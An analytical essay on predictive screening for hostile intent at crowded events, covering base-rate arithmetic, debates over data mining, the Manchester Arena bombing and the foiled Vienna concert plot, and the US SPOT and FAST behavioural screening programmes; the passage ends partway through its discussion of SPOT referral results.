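# Predictive screening for hostile intent at mass events

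## What it means to flag a person, and why rare threats produce false alarms

Predictive screening sorts many people by their estimated likelihood of doing harm, before any of them has committed an offence. Police forces, intelligence agencies, border services and private companies have all tried it. It is appealing for mass events because a single attacker in a stadium or concert hall has tens of thousands of people within reach. Screening usually produces a flag, which marks a named or visible person for extra attention or action.

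Screeners look for hostile intent, a person's present purpose to harm others. No instrument observes intent directly, so someone has to infer it from what cameras, sensors and databases record. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) distinguishes intent from capability, which shows in training or the purchase of suspect items. Evidence of intent includes whom a person talks to, which organisations they support and what they read online. The report considers judgements of intent much more subjective, and warns that suspicion based on associations and reading leads towards guilt by association. It does not rule out such evidence, but it calls for special precautions.

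### What predictive screening is not

Public debate often confuses predictive screening with other security work at the same gates, such as the search for weapons. A metal detector or bag scanner responds to an object, and when it sounds, a guard opens the bag and soon knows whether the alarm was right. These quick checks also let software learn the job. The National Research Council explained that examples of dangerous and harmless bags accumulate quickly because many travellers pack forbidden items by accident and inspectors can open any bag. Guards cannot check a spectator's intentions in this way.

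Identity matching establishes who someone is. A camera system may compare faces in a queue with a watchlist, a list of people that an agency has drawn up in advance. A hit is a match between a person and a file entry or rule that no one has reviewed yet. A hit can be accurate even if the person is harmless, because whoever compiled the list judged the danger earlier and may have judged it badly. Some watchlists therefore depend on predictions about who is dangerous.

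Event detection software reports situations, such as an intrusion or a dense crowd, without assessing any person. Its alerts send staff to a place. France tried this software around the 2024 Paris Olympics.

### The data and the consequences

Predictive screening relies mostly on personal data streams, the data that people generate continuously or repeatedly, such as location, purchases, posts, travel, heart rate and camera images. The National Research Council's list of everyday sources includes card payments, phone calls, bank accounts, prescriptions, parcels, loan applications and security camera footage. Agencies add their own police and border-crossing records. Some programmes also measure facial expression, voice tone or pulse, though the council's committee found no scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from such signals.

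Joining these sources creates new errors and can attach a stranger's record to a spectator's name. The National Research Council reports that even in well-designed studies by the US Census Bureau, automated matching could reliably pair only about 75 per cent of people across files, partly because some people appeared in only one file.

Responses to a flag range from a second look at the camera image to arrest and detention. An operator may open a few more records, a steward may start a conversation, or an officer may search a bag. Heavier responses include refusal of entry, covert surveillance and an order to stay away from a city. Before anyone acts on the person flagged, someone may check the flag, a step called human review. Its value depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the computer. The National Research Council warned that reviewers, especially young and inexperienced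 ones, too easily play safe and accept the computer's conclusion.

### The base-rate problem

How many of those responses fall on the wrong people depends on a few quantities. The base rate is the share of screened people who are threats. Sensitivity is the share of threats that a system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Geer and Roytman (2018) point out in *Remember the Recall* that librarians call sensitivity "recall" and that raising it also raises false positives.

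Many official documents give a "false-positive rate" that is actually the proportion of alerts that are wrong (one minus precision), rather than the proportion of harmless people who are flagged. The two numbers can differ by a factor of many thousands. If a system wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people, more than 99 per cent of its alerts may be wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects these quantities. It is simplest in odds, where odds of 1 to 9 mean one threat for every nine harmless people:

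odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

The ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a threat than to flag a harmless person.

Suppose a stadium holds 80,000 spectators, one of whom is an attacker, and a screening system has 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, which are generous figures for detecting intent. The system would flag about 800 harmless spectators and have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the attacker too. Its precision would be about 0.11 per cent, meaning that nearly 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. A flag would still be informative, because it would multiply the odds that a spectator is the attacker by 90 (the likelihood ratio), from 1:79,999 to about 1:889.

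Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would lift the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100, so any large improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate. For one flag in ten to be right, the odds after a flag have to be 1 to 9, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 8,900. If sensitivity stays the same, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the system just described.

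All of this assumes that an attacker is at the event, which is almost never true. If one event in 10,000 has an attacker, screeners face one threat among 800 million spectators. Over those 10,000 events, the original system would make 8 million false flags and have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the one attacker.

| Attackers present | False-positive rate | False flags per event | Chance that a flag is right |
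|---|---|---|---|
| One at every event | 1 in 100 | 800 | 1 in 890 |
| One at every event | 1 in 9,900 | 8 | 1 in 10 |
| One at one event in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 800 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| One at one event in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 8 | 1 in 90,000 |
| One at one event in 10,000 | 1 in 99 million | 0.0008 | 1 in 10 |

(Every row assumes 80,000 spectators and 90 per cent sensitivity.)

An operator could not even find out which row of the table applies. Investigators can estimate the false-positive rate by following up a sample of flagged people. Sensitivity is far harder to estimate because, as the National Research Council observed, it is essentially impossible to know that a system has missed a terrorist until that person has acted. An operator who sees one attacker in 10,000 events will never collect enough cases to tell a sensitivity of 90 per cent from one of 30 per cent.

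Collecting more data does not necessarily prevent false alarms, because innocent people can match many warning signs by chance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching, and a rule that flags anyone who matches 15 or more. The probability of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is around 10 to the power of minus 35, but the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and about 226 innocent people in every million match at least 15.

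At 226 false alerts per million people, the stadium would have only about 18 false flags. Pollanen counts a system as failing when at least one false alert is nearly certain, which is a stricter standard than any police force would adopt. The greater worry is how quickly false alerts increase as indicators are added. If the operator doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and false alerts rise to about 83,000 per million. A higher threshold would bring them down again but reduce sensitivity, which Pollanen's model leaves out because it treats everyone as innocent. The National Research Council made a related point about searches for unusual behaviour. The more characteristics an analyst considers together, the more likely an ordinary person's combination of them is to look odd.

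### When acting on a flag is worth it

Low precision does not by itself make a flag useless. Whether 0.11 per cent is good enough depends on what happens next, and a short calculation makes the dependence explicit. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, C the cost of the response to an innocent person, and B the benefit of that response when the threat is real. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. The gain is larger when

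p > C / (C + B)

Suppose that a two-minute chat with a steward does one unit of harm to an innocent spectator, and that stopping an attacker prevents a million units. A chat might expose only one attacker in ten, so its B is 100,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 100,000. The stadium flag, at 1 in 890, is well above that. Now suppose that police detain the flagged person for the evening. That stops the attacker for certain, so B is the full million, but it might do an innocent person 10,000 units of harm through fear, humiliation and a missed match. The threshold rises to about 1 per cent, roughly nine times the flag's probability. If only one event in 10,000 has an attacker, the flag doesn't justify even the chat.

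These values are invented, and readers can change them. Setting values is useful because it makes disagreements specific. A person who favours detention at 0.11 per cent must believe that stopping the attack is worth more than 889 wrongful detentions. C should also include staff time. Eight hundred two-minute chats take stewards about 27 hours, during which they are not watching the perimeter.

The National Research Council reached the same rule in words, arguing that technology can rank people by score but a human being has to decide where to draw the line. It said the line should be higher when a mistake means a refused flight than when it means an analyst reads a few more records. The committee granted that a missed terrorist may do far more harm than a false alarm, but called the "better to be safe than sorry" argument fallacious because a realistic system has to flag an enormous number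 of innocent people to avoid missing one attacker.

The committee also held that, regardless of any such calculation, officials should never arrest or search someone, or deny them rights, solely because of a data-mining result. Under the cost formula, a large enough B justifies anything, including mass detention on a one-in-a-million suspicion. The committee's prohibition applies however large B is, and readers who find the formula's implication monstrous have a reason to want a fixed limit alongside it.

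### The case against predicting terrorists

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that agencies should stop trying to find unknown terrorists by statistical pattern. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published the short paper in December 2006, and it became a standard statement of the problem. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper directed information policy studies at Cato. They opposed predictive data mining, which searches large data sets for statistical signs of a terrorist without starting from a suspect, but accepted what they called subject-based analysis, in which investigators trace links from a known suspect to other people.

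Their first objection was that major terrorist attacks were too rare and too varied to reveal a pattern. Retailers can predict what shoppers will do because they have millions of past purchases to study, and banks see thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks came once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. An agency might instead treat anything unusual as suspicious, but a terrorist could defeat that by behaving as normally as possible.

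The authors then argued that even a good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. They imagined a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that catches 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Given to 300 million Americans, the test would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A search for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 with 99 per cent accuracy would likewise have produced some three million suspects. Advertisers tolerate errors on this scale because a misdirected leaflet wastes only about a dollar and a moment of someone's time. Testifying to the US Senate a month later, Harper (2007) said that errors in the search for terrorists would instead lead to investigations of law-abiding people on the basis of "entirely lawful and innocent behavior".

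The paper's one real case is more ambiguous than Jonas and Harper allowed. Shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he thought suggested terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper described this as a "false positive rate" above 99 per cent. In the terms defined above, that figure is the false share of alerts; the false-positive rate was about 0.0004 per cent, or 1,195 people out of some 300 million. A list on which one name in 240 was a hijacker would have been very valuable on 10 September. But Asher drew it up afterwards, when the attackers and their methods were public knowledge, and Jonas and Harper were right that success in hindsight is little evidence that a method would find the next plot. They thought the better lesson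 of 2001 was that US agencies had failed to search in earnest for two hijackers they already knew of, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who were living in the country under their own names.

Two years later the National Research Council, a less partisan source, reached a similar view. Its committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. The committee agreed that the shortage of examples was a severe problem, and it knew of no data set that contained both terrorists and ordinary people, correctly labelled. It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then running. Pattern-recognition software has improved greatly since 2008, but it still learns from examples, and there are still few attackers to learn from.

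The committee was more open to data analysis than Jonas and Harper were. It expected software to help analysts prioritize cases and search for patterns known from earlier plots, provided that a person judged the results. It also wanted redress for anyone such a programme wrongly harmed.

### The reply: a screen only has to narrow the search

Some computer scientists thought the critics had argued against a system nobody would build. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) had already made this objection in *Information Awareness*. The usual false-alarm calculations are based on a program that treats each person in isolation, answers only yes or no, and makes a single pass through the data. A realistic program would rank people by score, use the connections between them, and work in stages, examining fewer people more closely at each one. Jensen and his colleagues simulated such a design and found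 that it was far more accurate and needed much less data in its later stages, though they stressed that their model was a simple illustration.

*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007) answered Jonas and Harper directly at the same Senate hearing. Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, conceded that a classifier with 99.9 per cent accuracy, looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, would flag about 300,000 innocent people and 2,997 real terrorists. But Taipale argued that nobody need arrest the 300,000. The tool should instead be judged by its "lift", the improvement over an investigator's success rate without it, and any appreciable lift would help an agency use its limited attention better. On the lack of past attacks to learn from, Taipale answered that attacks have more common precursors, such as identity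 theft, weapons purchases and reconnaissance, and that separate models could learn to spot each.

Lift measures how a flagging system compares with random searches. The National Research Council imagined a fake metal detector that buzzes at random for 30 per cent of visitors, each of whom a guard then searches. It would find 30 per cent of the weapons, and it might deter some people from bringing one if they didn't know it was fake. A flagging system justifies its intrusion only to the extent that it does better than random searches of the same number of people.

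Staging removes most of the false alarms in the stadium example. If everyone flagged goes through a second check with the same 90 per cent sensitivity and 1 per cent false-positive rate as the first, about eight of the 800 innocent people remain under suspicion. The two likelihood ratios of 90 multiply, which raises precision from 0.11 per cent to about 9 per cent, while the chance of catching the attacker falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Staging also suits the cost rule, since staff can begin with mild responses and save severe ones for the few people still under suspicion at the end.

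The multiplication holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the camera flags a man for sweating and pacing, and the officer who approaches him also treats sweating and pacing as suspicious, the second check clears hardly anyone. A background check on his name would be closer to independent. Mass events pose a further difficulty because an attacker may have planned alone. Taipale's staged systems find attackers missed at an early stage by following links from those they catch, and work best where group ties are strong. A lone attacker has no such links. The National Research Council saw the same weakness in its own suggestion that analysts score groups instead of individuals, which might clear a lone attacker along with innocent people.

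Screening in stages also needs to start with a group in which threats are relatively common. If only one event in 10,000 has an attacker, two independent checks still flag about 99,000 innocent people for every attacker. Taipale's design therefore begins with a "risk-adjusted" population, in which threats are more common than among the public. If investigators start with 1,000 people about whom they hold some specific information, and one is a real threat, a single check with the original 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate produces about ten false flags and a precision of about 8 per cent. The two sides largely agree on this use. As Taipale pointed out, Jonas had written earlier in 2006 that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding whom to pursue first when an agency already has too many people of interest.

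## Manchester Arena and the Vienna concert plot: warnings before attacks on crowds

Investigators sometimes start with specific information about a dangerous person, and the case for flagging is strongest when they fail to use it. On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb as the audience left an Ariana Grande concert at Manchester Arena. A member of the public had reported him to a guard sixteen minutes earlier, and MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had first received information about him in 2010. In August 2024 Austrian police received a warning about a man who planned to attack Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, and arrested him in time.

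Many people conclude from such cases that anyone who holds a credible warning about an identifiable person has a duty to respond in some way to protect the crowd. Whether that duty also supports screening everyone depends on how the warnings arose and how many harmless people seemed just as suspicious.

### Sixteen minutes in the foyer

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2021), the volume on arena security from Sir John Saunders's public inquiry into the bombing, reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute. Abedi waited in the City Room, a public foyer outside the arena doors where parents gathered to collect their children. People could enter it without a bag search. He sat for nearly an hour on a raised level, in a spot the security cameras did not cover.

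Christopher Wild, who was there with his partner to collect her daughter, noticed Abedi at 22:12 and thought he was hiding. Wild asked Abedi what was in his large backpack and got no meaningful answer. Fearing a bomb, Wild spoke at 22:15 to Mohammed Agha, a guard for the crowd-management company Showsec. Agha replied that he already knew about the man, and Wild felt "fobbed off".

Agha had no radio. He knew that he should tell a supervisor, and one was standing less than 30 metres away. Saunders accepted that Agha made some attempt to catch the supervisor's attention but judged it inadequate. About seven minutes later Agha called over a colleague who had a radio, Kyle Lawler, and both men said they went to look at Abedi. Lawler found him fidgety and sensed that something was wrong. But he had not heard of any threat, and he testified that he feared being branded a racist and getting into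 trouble if he was mistaken. He tried the radio but could not get through because someone else was talking. He left the foyer without telling anyone else, and the bomb exploded at 22:31.

Wild testified that he would have gone to a police officer if he had seen one. The British Transport Police had instructed at least one officer to be in the foyer from about 22:00, but none was there. A Showsec supervisor had walked through shortly before Wild raised the alarm, but he was mainly checking that the exits were clear and did not go up to the raised level. Saunders held both guards and Showsec responsible for the failure to act on Wild's report, and found that the company had not trained Agha adequately.

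Saunders thought that if there had been a prompt report, Abedi would likely still have detonated the bomb, but it was highly likely that fewer people would have died. The event manager testified that she could have shut the foyer doors and sent the audience out by other exits within minutes. Eleven of the 22 victims came through those doors after 22:30.

Lawler was afraid of making a false accusation, but alerting the control room did not require one. Staff there would have turned a camera towards Abedi or sent a supervisor to look at him, and a harmless man might never have noticed. Under the rule from the previous section, such a mild response needs very little evidence. Suppose one person at every concert worries a bystander as much as Abedi worried Wild, and one concert in 10,000 has an attacker, who always causes such worry. About one report in 10,000 then concerns an attacker. On the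 illustrative values used earlier, that is enough to justify a steward's conversation but far too little to justify an evening's detention. If bystanders made ten such reports at every concert, only about one in 100,000 would concern an attacker, which is at the threshold for a conversation.

Guards also have good reason to worry about racism when deciding whether to report someone. If they report young men because of their ethnicity, there will be more reports, each will be less useful, and the same people will be singled out at every event. Wild was concerned about what Abedi was doing, which is the kind of reason guards can explain to a supervisor and to the man himself.

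### Which signs meant anything at the time

People who watch the camera footage now know that Abedi was the bomber, which makes him look suspicious throughout. He was bent under a heavy backpack and overdressed for a warm night when he walked past two police community support officers and two Showsec staff before the attack. The Manchester Arena Inquiry did not criticise any of the four. The arena stands above a railway station and beside a tram stop, and the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, observed that a heavy bag was not unusual there, even on someone wearing a hat and too many clothes. No one counted the other travellers who fitted that description, so the number of false alarms it would have produced is unknown.

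Later signs were more telling because fewer harmless people would have shown them. Abedi had returned to the same hidden place, he was too young to be a parent waiting for a teenager, and the concert was about to end. Several members of the public thought he looked out of place. But a woman working in the foyer who noticed him told the inquiry she had not found him suspicious.

Saunders believed that full camera coverage would probably have exposed Abedi if someone had been watching the screens. This supports using attentive staff with a clear view much more strongly than it supports using software that scores a whole audience. A system that screened only ticket-holders inside the arena would have missed Abedi, because he attacked from outside the doors.

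### What MI5 held

MI5 opened a file on Abedi in March 2014 as a "subject of interest", its term for someone it investigates as a suspected threat to national security. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2023), in its volume on whether the authorities could have prevented the attack, found that MI5 closed the file four months later because he had little contact with the people it was watching. Saunders considered the closure reasonable. In 2015 MI5 linked Abedi to a phone number once used to contact a man suspected of helping others travel to Syria. It also learned that he was in touch with a longstanding suspect who had once belonged to an extremist group in Libya.

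For part of 2015 and 2016 investigators treated Abedi as a significant contact in another case without formally reopening his file, so nobody had to make the risk assessment that closing the file would have required. Saunders concluded that the authorities should have referred Abedi to Prevent, a government programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, in those years, though he doubted that Abedi would have cooperated.

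MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Salman Abedi in the months before he attacked the Manchester Arena. Their content remains secret. In her *Statement on reviews into the attacks in Manchester and London* (2017), Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, told Parliament that MI5 had assessed the intelligence as unrelated to terrorism and that its relevance was visible only in retrospect. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, questioned the officers who had handled the intelligence in closed hearings and rejected that account. The officer who assessed the first piece had wondered at the time whether it mattered to national security. All three officers who dealt with the second saw that the two together might point to terrorism.

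One MI5 officer thought the second piece of intelligence about Salman Abedi might be pressing, but did not discuss it with colleagues at once or write it up the same day. Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step that Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, considered proportionate and justified. The step might have led officers to treat Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May 2017 as extremely serious. They could then have followed him, or police could have stopped him at the airport.

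Reviewers and MI5 have described the chance of preventing the attack in different words, but none has judged prevention probable. MI5's 2017 review concluded that stopping the plot would have been unlikely even with a new investigation. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017), a senior barrister's independent assessment of the internal reviews, found it "conceivable" that the authorities might have averted the attack. Saunders, who unlike Anderson had questioned the frontline officers, found a "realistic possibility" of obtaining intelligence that might have led to prevention, but declined to say that prevention was more likely than not. In MI5's *Response to Manchester Arena Inquiry report*, Director General Ken McCallum said there had been a "slim chance" of preventing the attack and apologised. Saunders's finding matters mainly because it showed that officers had recognised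 the warning before the attack.

### How many others looked like Abedi

In 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 active subjects of interest and more than 20,000 closed ones. Anderson counted six attackers across the four attacks in London and Manchester between March and June that year. MI5 was actively investigating one of them and had closed its files on two others, including Abedi.

Those figures give a rough measure of how well a closed file predicted an attack. Only 2 of the 20,000 closed subjects, or 1 in 10,000, carried out attacks that spring. The three attackers whom MI5 did not know came from a population of about 66 million, or 1 in 22 million. A closed subject was some 2,000 times as likely to attack as a person whom MI5 had never investigated. The estimate leaves out plotters whom the authorities stopped. It also probably overstates the danger from closed subjects in a normal year, because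 it comes from an unusually bad one.

MI5 already had an automated process, CLEMATIS, that checked data on closed subjects for preset triggers. By 3 March 2017, more than eleven weeks before the attack, it had flagged Abedi. Staff scheduled a meeting for 31 May to consider him and others, but the attack happened nine days before that date. The flag was correct, but the precision of the process is unknown because MI5 has not published how many other people it flagged. The Sunday Post's *Manchester bombings could have been prevented had the cards fallen differently* reported from Anderson's review that Abedi was one of a "small number", whereas the Manchester Arena Inquiry referred to a "significant number".

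Saunders did not count the late meeting as a missed opportunity. The reviewers would have had no information that investigators lacked, so an earlier meeting would have brought only a "fresh pair of eyes". He still thought the flag showed that this kind of analysis was useful and urged MI5 to put more time into it.

Such a tool is more promising here than at a stadium gate because threats are less rare in this group. The imaginary stadium check from the previous section would wrongly flag about 200 of the 20,000 closed subjects, and about one flag in 110 would be correct.

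Even a few hundred flags take staff time to examine. Anderson (2019) warned in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*, a follow-up for the government, that new automated searches could generate large numbers of leads on closed subjects, and that staff who sorted them would not be available for urgent investigations. He could not tell whether the extra leads would be good enough to justify moving those staff. Trial centres set up after the attacks give one indication. They assessed newly closed, high-risk subjects with the help of local authorities, and only 10 to 20 per cent showed more than minimal changes in behaviour, which surprised staff.

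Anderson distinguished signs of an imminent attack, such as attempts to obtain firearms, from general signs, such as personal frustration or a change in habits. He thought general signs might be appropriate for assessing people already under suspicion, but that using them to search the whole population would be more controversial.

MI5 witnesses told the Manchester Arena Inquiry that they could not investigate everyone who returned from Libya, because people had legitimate reasons to go there. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, agreed that MI5 needed a threshold but thought the existing one was too high and too crude, especially as government analysts had warned in 2010 about radicalisation among young Libyans in Manchester. He also did not want his findings to lead MI5 to assume the worst about every piece of intelligence, since that would take officers away from the cases where they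 could do the most good.

Some warnings could be recognised only after the attack. In early 2017, a convicted terrorist with an illicit phone in prison called the same number eleven times, and three of the calls connected. Saunders criticised the police for being slow to obtain the billing records, but found that the delay made no difference because no one knew the number was Abedi's until detectives investigated the bombing. By contrast, the intelligence that MI5 received in early 2017 already concerned a named man whom officers could have investigated.

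### Vienna: a lead that police followed

Austrian police arrested the main suspect in the Vienna plot, whom the authorities call Beran A., on 7 August 2024, the day before the first of three concerts. They arrested him in a town about an hour's drive from Vienna and did not need to search the audience. David Cohen, then deputy director of the CIA, said publicly later that month that US intelligence had given Austria the information that made the arrests possible.

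The promoter, Barracuda Music, cancelled all three concerts that evening after officials confirmed a plan to attack the stadium. The main suspect was already in custody, but nobody could rule out undiscovered accomplices. The cancellations affected close to 200,000 ticket-holders and put no individuals under further suspicion. Cancelling would have been disproportionate after an ordinary screening alert, but it was defensible here because officials had identified a suspect, a place and a date.

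The courts have removed much of the doubt that foiled plots often leave about whether the suspect would have gone through with the attack. Beran A pleaded guilty to planning the attack, according to KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, and an Austrian court sentenced him in May 2026 to 15 years in prison. In August 2025, a Berlin court had convicted a Syrian teenager of supporting the plot from Germany and given him a suspended sentence. Reuters' *Would-be Taylor Swift concert attacker loses privacy case against Disney* (2026) described a later lawsuit that Beran A brought over a documentary series that briefly showed his parents' home. The judge ruled against him in September, partly because he had not lived there for two years, and his lawyer said that he would appeal.

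The Vienna case is good evidence that following a specific lead can work, but weak evidence of how often it does, because no one has published how many similar warnings Austrian police received that summer and found to be unfounded. Even if nine in ten such leads were wrong, they would still be far more reliable than the stadium flag described earlier.

Supporters of mass surveillance can fairly reply that a specific lead about one man may begin with an agency's collection of many people's messages. Cohen did not explain how US intelligence learned of the plot. The Vienna case shows that police did not need to screen concert-goers, but it does not settle how much data agencies should gather beforehand.

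### The duty to protect, and the 2025 Act

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person from a criminal and failed to take reasonable steps. The court added that this duty to protect must not impose an impossible burden. In *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017), which concerned the 2004 Beslan school siege, it extended the duty to threatened members of the public because the Russian authorities had sufficiently specific advance information about an attack.

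Both judgments favour following up warnings. Supporters of wider screening can cite the words "ought to have known" to argue that an agency able to search its records for danger ought to do so. This argument is persuasive for MI5's closed files, which concern people whom officers once had reason to investigate, but it weakens as the group being screened grows and real threats become rarer within it.

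The Manchester Arena Inquiry found that the arena's operator, SMG, already had a statutory duty to take reasonably practicable steps to keep event-goers in the foyer safe from terrorism. The trade magazine Access All Areas reported that Saunders also supported a new law based on "Martyn's Law", for which Figen Murray had campaigned since her son, Martyn Hett, died in the attack.

Parliament passed that law in April 2025 as the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act. It covers premises where 200 or more people may reasonably be expected at one time. Those responsible must notify the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, and have workable procedures for evacuating people, moving them to safety indoors, locking the premises down and telling people what is happening. Those responsible for premises or events where 800 or more may reasonably be expected must also take and document reasonably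 practicable measures to reduce vulnerability to attack, such as monitoring the site and its immediate surroundings, controlling movement in and out, and improving physical security. The government promised at least two years to prepare, so the duties were not due to apply before April 2027.

The Act's monitoring duty comes closest to requiring venues to flag individuals. A large arena might meet it with trained staff, better camera coverage and a reliable way to report someone who is behaving strangely. Such arrangements would have given Agha a radio and Lawler a clear instruction to report what he saw. The Act lets each venue decide which behaviour should prompt a report, and does not require venues to score spectators, compare their faces with a watchlist or investigate their backgrounds.

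## Reading behaviour and body signals: the US programmes SPOT and FAST

Salman Abedi's behaviour made Christopher Wild suspicious. After the attacks of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to turn that kind of judgement into a standard procedure. Its airport security agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception under a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). DHS researchers also tried to build a machine to do this, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which measured heart rate, breathing and pupil size from a distance. DHS (2011) proposed using it at border crossings and at "large public events such as sporting events or conventions".

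Reading behaviour doesn't require existing records on a person, so it might catch an attacker unknown to any agency, including one who plans alone. It might also work regardless of the weapon. PhysOrg's *'Mal-intent' may be the future of security* (2010), a news story about the research, described the aim as finding "the bomber, not just the bomb".

### Does hostile intent show?

SPOT and FAST assume that people who intend harm feel some unusual emotion, such as fear of capture, and that this emotion produces signs an observer can see or a sensor can measure. They also assume that observers can tell those signs from the ordinary nervousness of harmless people.

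Only the assumption that emotions produce signs has good support. The National Research Council rated the evidence as strongest for simple emotions and weak for deception, and found no scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from such signs.

Researchers have studied deception much more than intent, because an experimenter can easily ask a volunteer to lie. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies from 60 years. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concluded that people who judge deception from behaviour do as well as chance or slightly better. In a statement to Congress for GAO, also titled *Aviation Security*, Lord (2013) said that three of the reviews found an average accuracy of 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The fourth found no effect that differed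 significantly from chance.

If observers are right 54 per cent of the time about both lies and truths, a verdict of "lying" multiplies the odds that a person is lying by about 1.2. The imaginary stadium system described earlier multiplied the odds by 90, and nearly all its flags were still wrong.

Training does not seem to help much. One of the reviews compared people in fields such as law enforcement with untrained people and found no difference in their ability to detect deception. Common sense may even mislead observers, because most people expect liars to move their hands, feet and legs more, while experiments have found that liars move less.

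Some psychologists dispute the negative findings on detecting deception from behaviour. Paul Ekman, whose studies of facial expression influenced SPOT, taught about a thousand TSA screeners. He says that a properly trained observer can detect deception with 70 per cent accuracy from the face alone, and with nearly 100 per cent accuracy from the face, gestures and body movements together. But Ekman stopped publishing full details of his work, saying that scientists in hostile countries would read them, and other psychologists who tried his methods could not reproduce his results. Mark Frank, who has worked with Ekman, makes the stronger objection that too many of the experiments used students who had little to lose if caught lying. GAO replied that the studies it reviewed also included high-stakes settings, such as police interviews with an accused murderer.

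Even a good lie detector would not necessarily detect plans. According to GAO, a 2008 study for the Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US military, found no scientific evidence that observers could use bodily signals to infer future behaviour or intent. JASON also objected that supporters identified the telltale behaviour after an arrest, and that they treated the capture of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as evidence that the method could find terrorists.

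RAND, a US research institute, was more hopeful when it reviewed the field for the US Navy in 2013. It saw "unrealized potential" in behavioural indicators as one part of a system for detecting attacks. DHS cited this conclusion to defend SPOT, but RAND's review covered much more than watching passengers in queues. It included online posts, phone tracking and existing records as well as movement and physiology. RAND warned that most of the methods suffer from weak signals and false alarms, and that people can defeat some of them. It also said it could not judge SPOT because too little about the programme was public.

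RAND found several robust signs of lying in speech, mostly in the content of what people say. An analyst ideally needs a sample of how the person talks when telling the truth, and errors increase sharply without one. Stewards at a stadium gate have no such sample for strangers.

### SPOT, from the queue to the police

TSA began testing SPOT in October 2003. A pilot at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 examined whether the procedure was practical but did not measure whether it worked. TSA then deployed SPOT at 42 airports during fiscal year 2007. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) criticised the agency for taking the programme nationwide before validating its scientific basis.

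Officers worked in pairs near the security checkpoint. They scanned the queue, spoke briefly to passengers and compared each person with the "baseline", the way people normally behaved in that place at that time. This matters because a queue of people late for their flights looks anxious for reasons unrelated to terrorism. TSA trained the officers to recognise 94 signs and score what they saw using a points system. For planning, the agency assumed that one officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

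If a passenger's points reached a set threshold, the officers took the passenger and any travelling companions aside. They searched the passenger and the bags, checked travel documents and made casual conversation while still watching for signs. According to TSA, this stage lasted 13 minutes on average. Most people then went on to their flights. If the score passed a higher threshold, or if the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police, who could question the passenger, run a criminal background check, and release, detain or arrest them. A senior TSA official at the airport decided whether the passenger could proceed.

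This design had some of the merits of the staged screening that Taipale recommended, since it started with a glance and involved the police in only a small minority of cases. Its weakness was that the same officers kept looking for the same kind of signs in someone they already suspected. The bag search was a more independent check, though every passenger already went through weapons screening.

A passenger flagged under the procedure could be detained for hours. In August 2009 officers at Philadelphia airport picked out Nicholas George, a 22-year-old student at Pomona College in California. In his bag, screeners found flash cards he was using to study Arabic and a book they considered critical of US foreign policy. A supervisor questioned him about his views on the 2001 attacks. Police handcuffed him and held him for four hours, and FBI agents questioned him before he left without charge.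 It is unclear which behaviour first drew the officers' attention. The cards and the book appear to have confirmed their suspicion, though they would not have justified it by themselves.

### What the referrals produced

In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, SPOT officers at the 49 airports that GAO analysed sent about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They called the police about 8,700 of them, and the police arrested 365, less than 1 per cent of the 61,000. The extra screening took 13 minutes per passenger, or roughly 13,000 hours in total.

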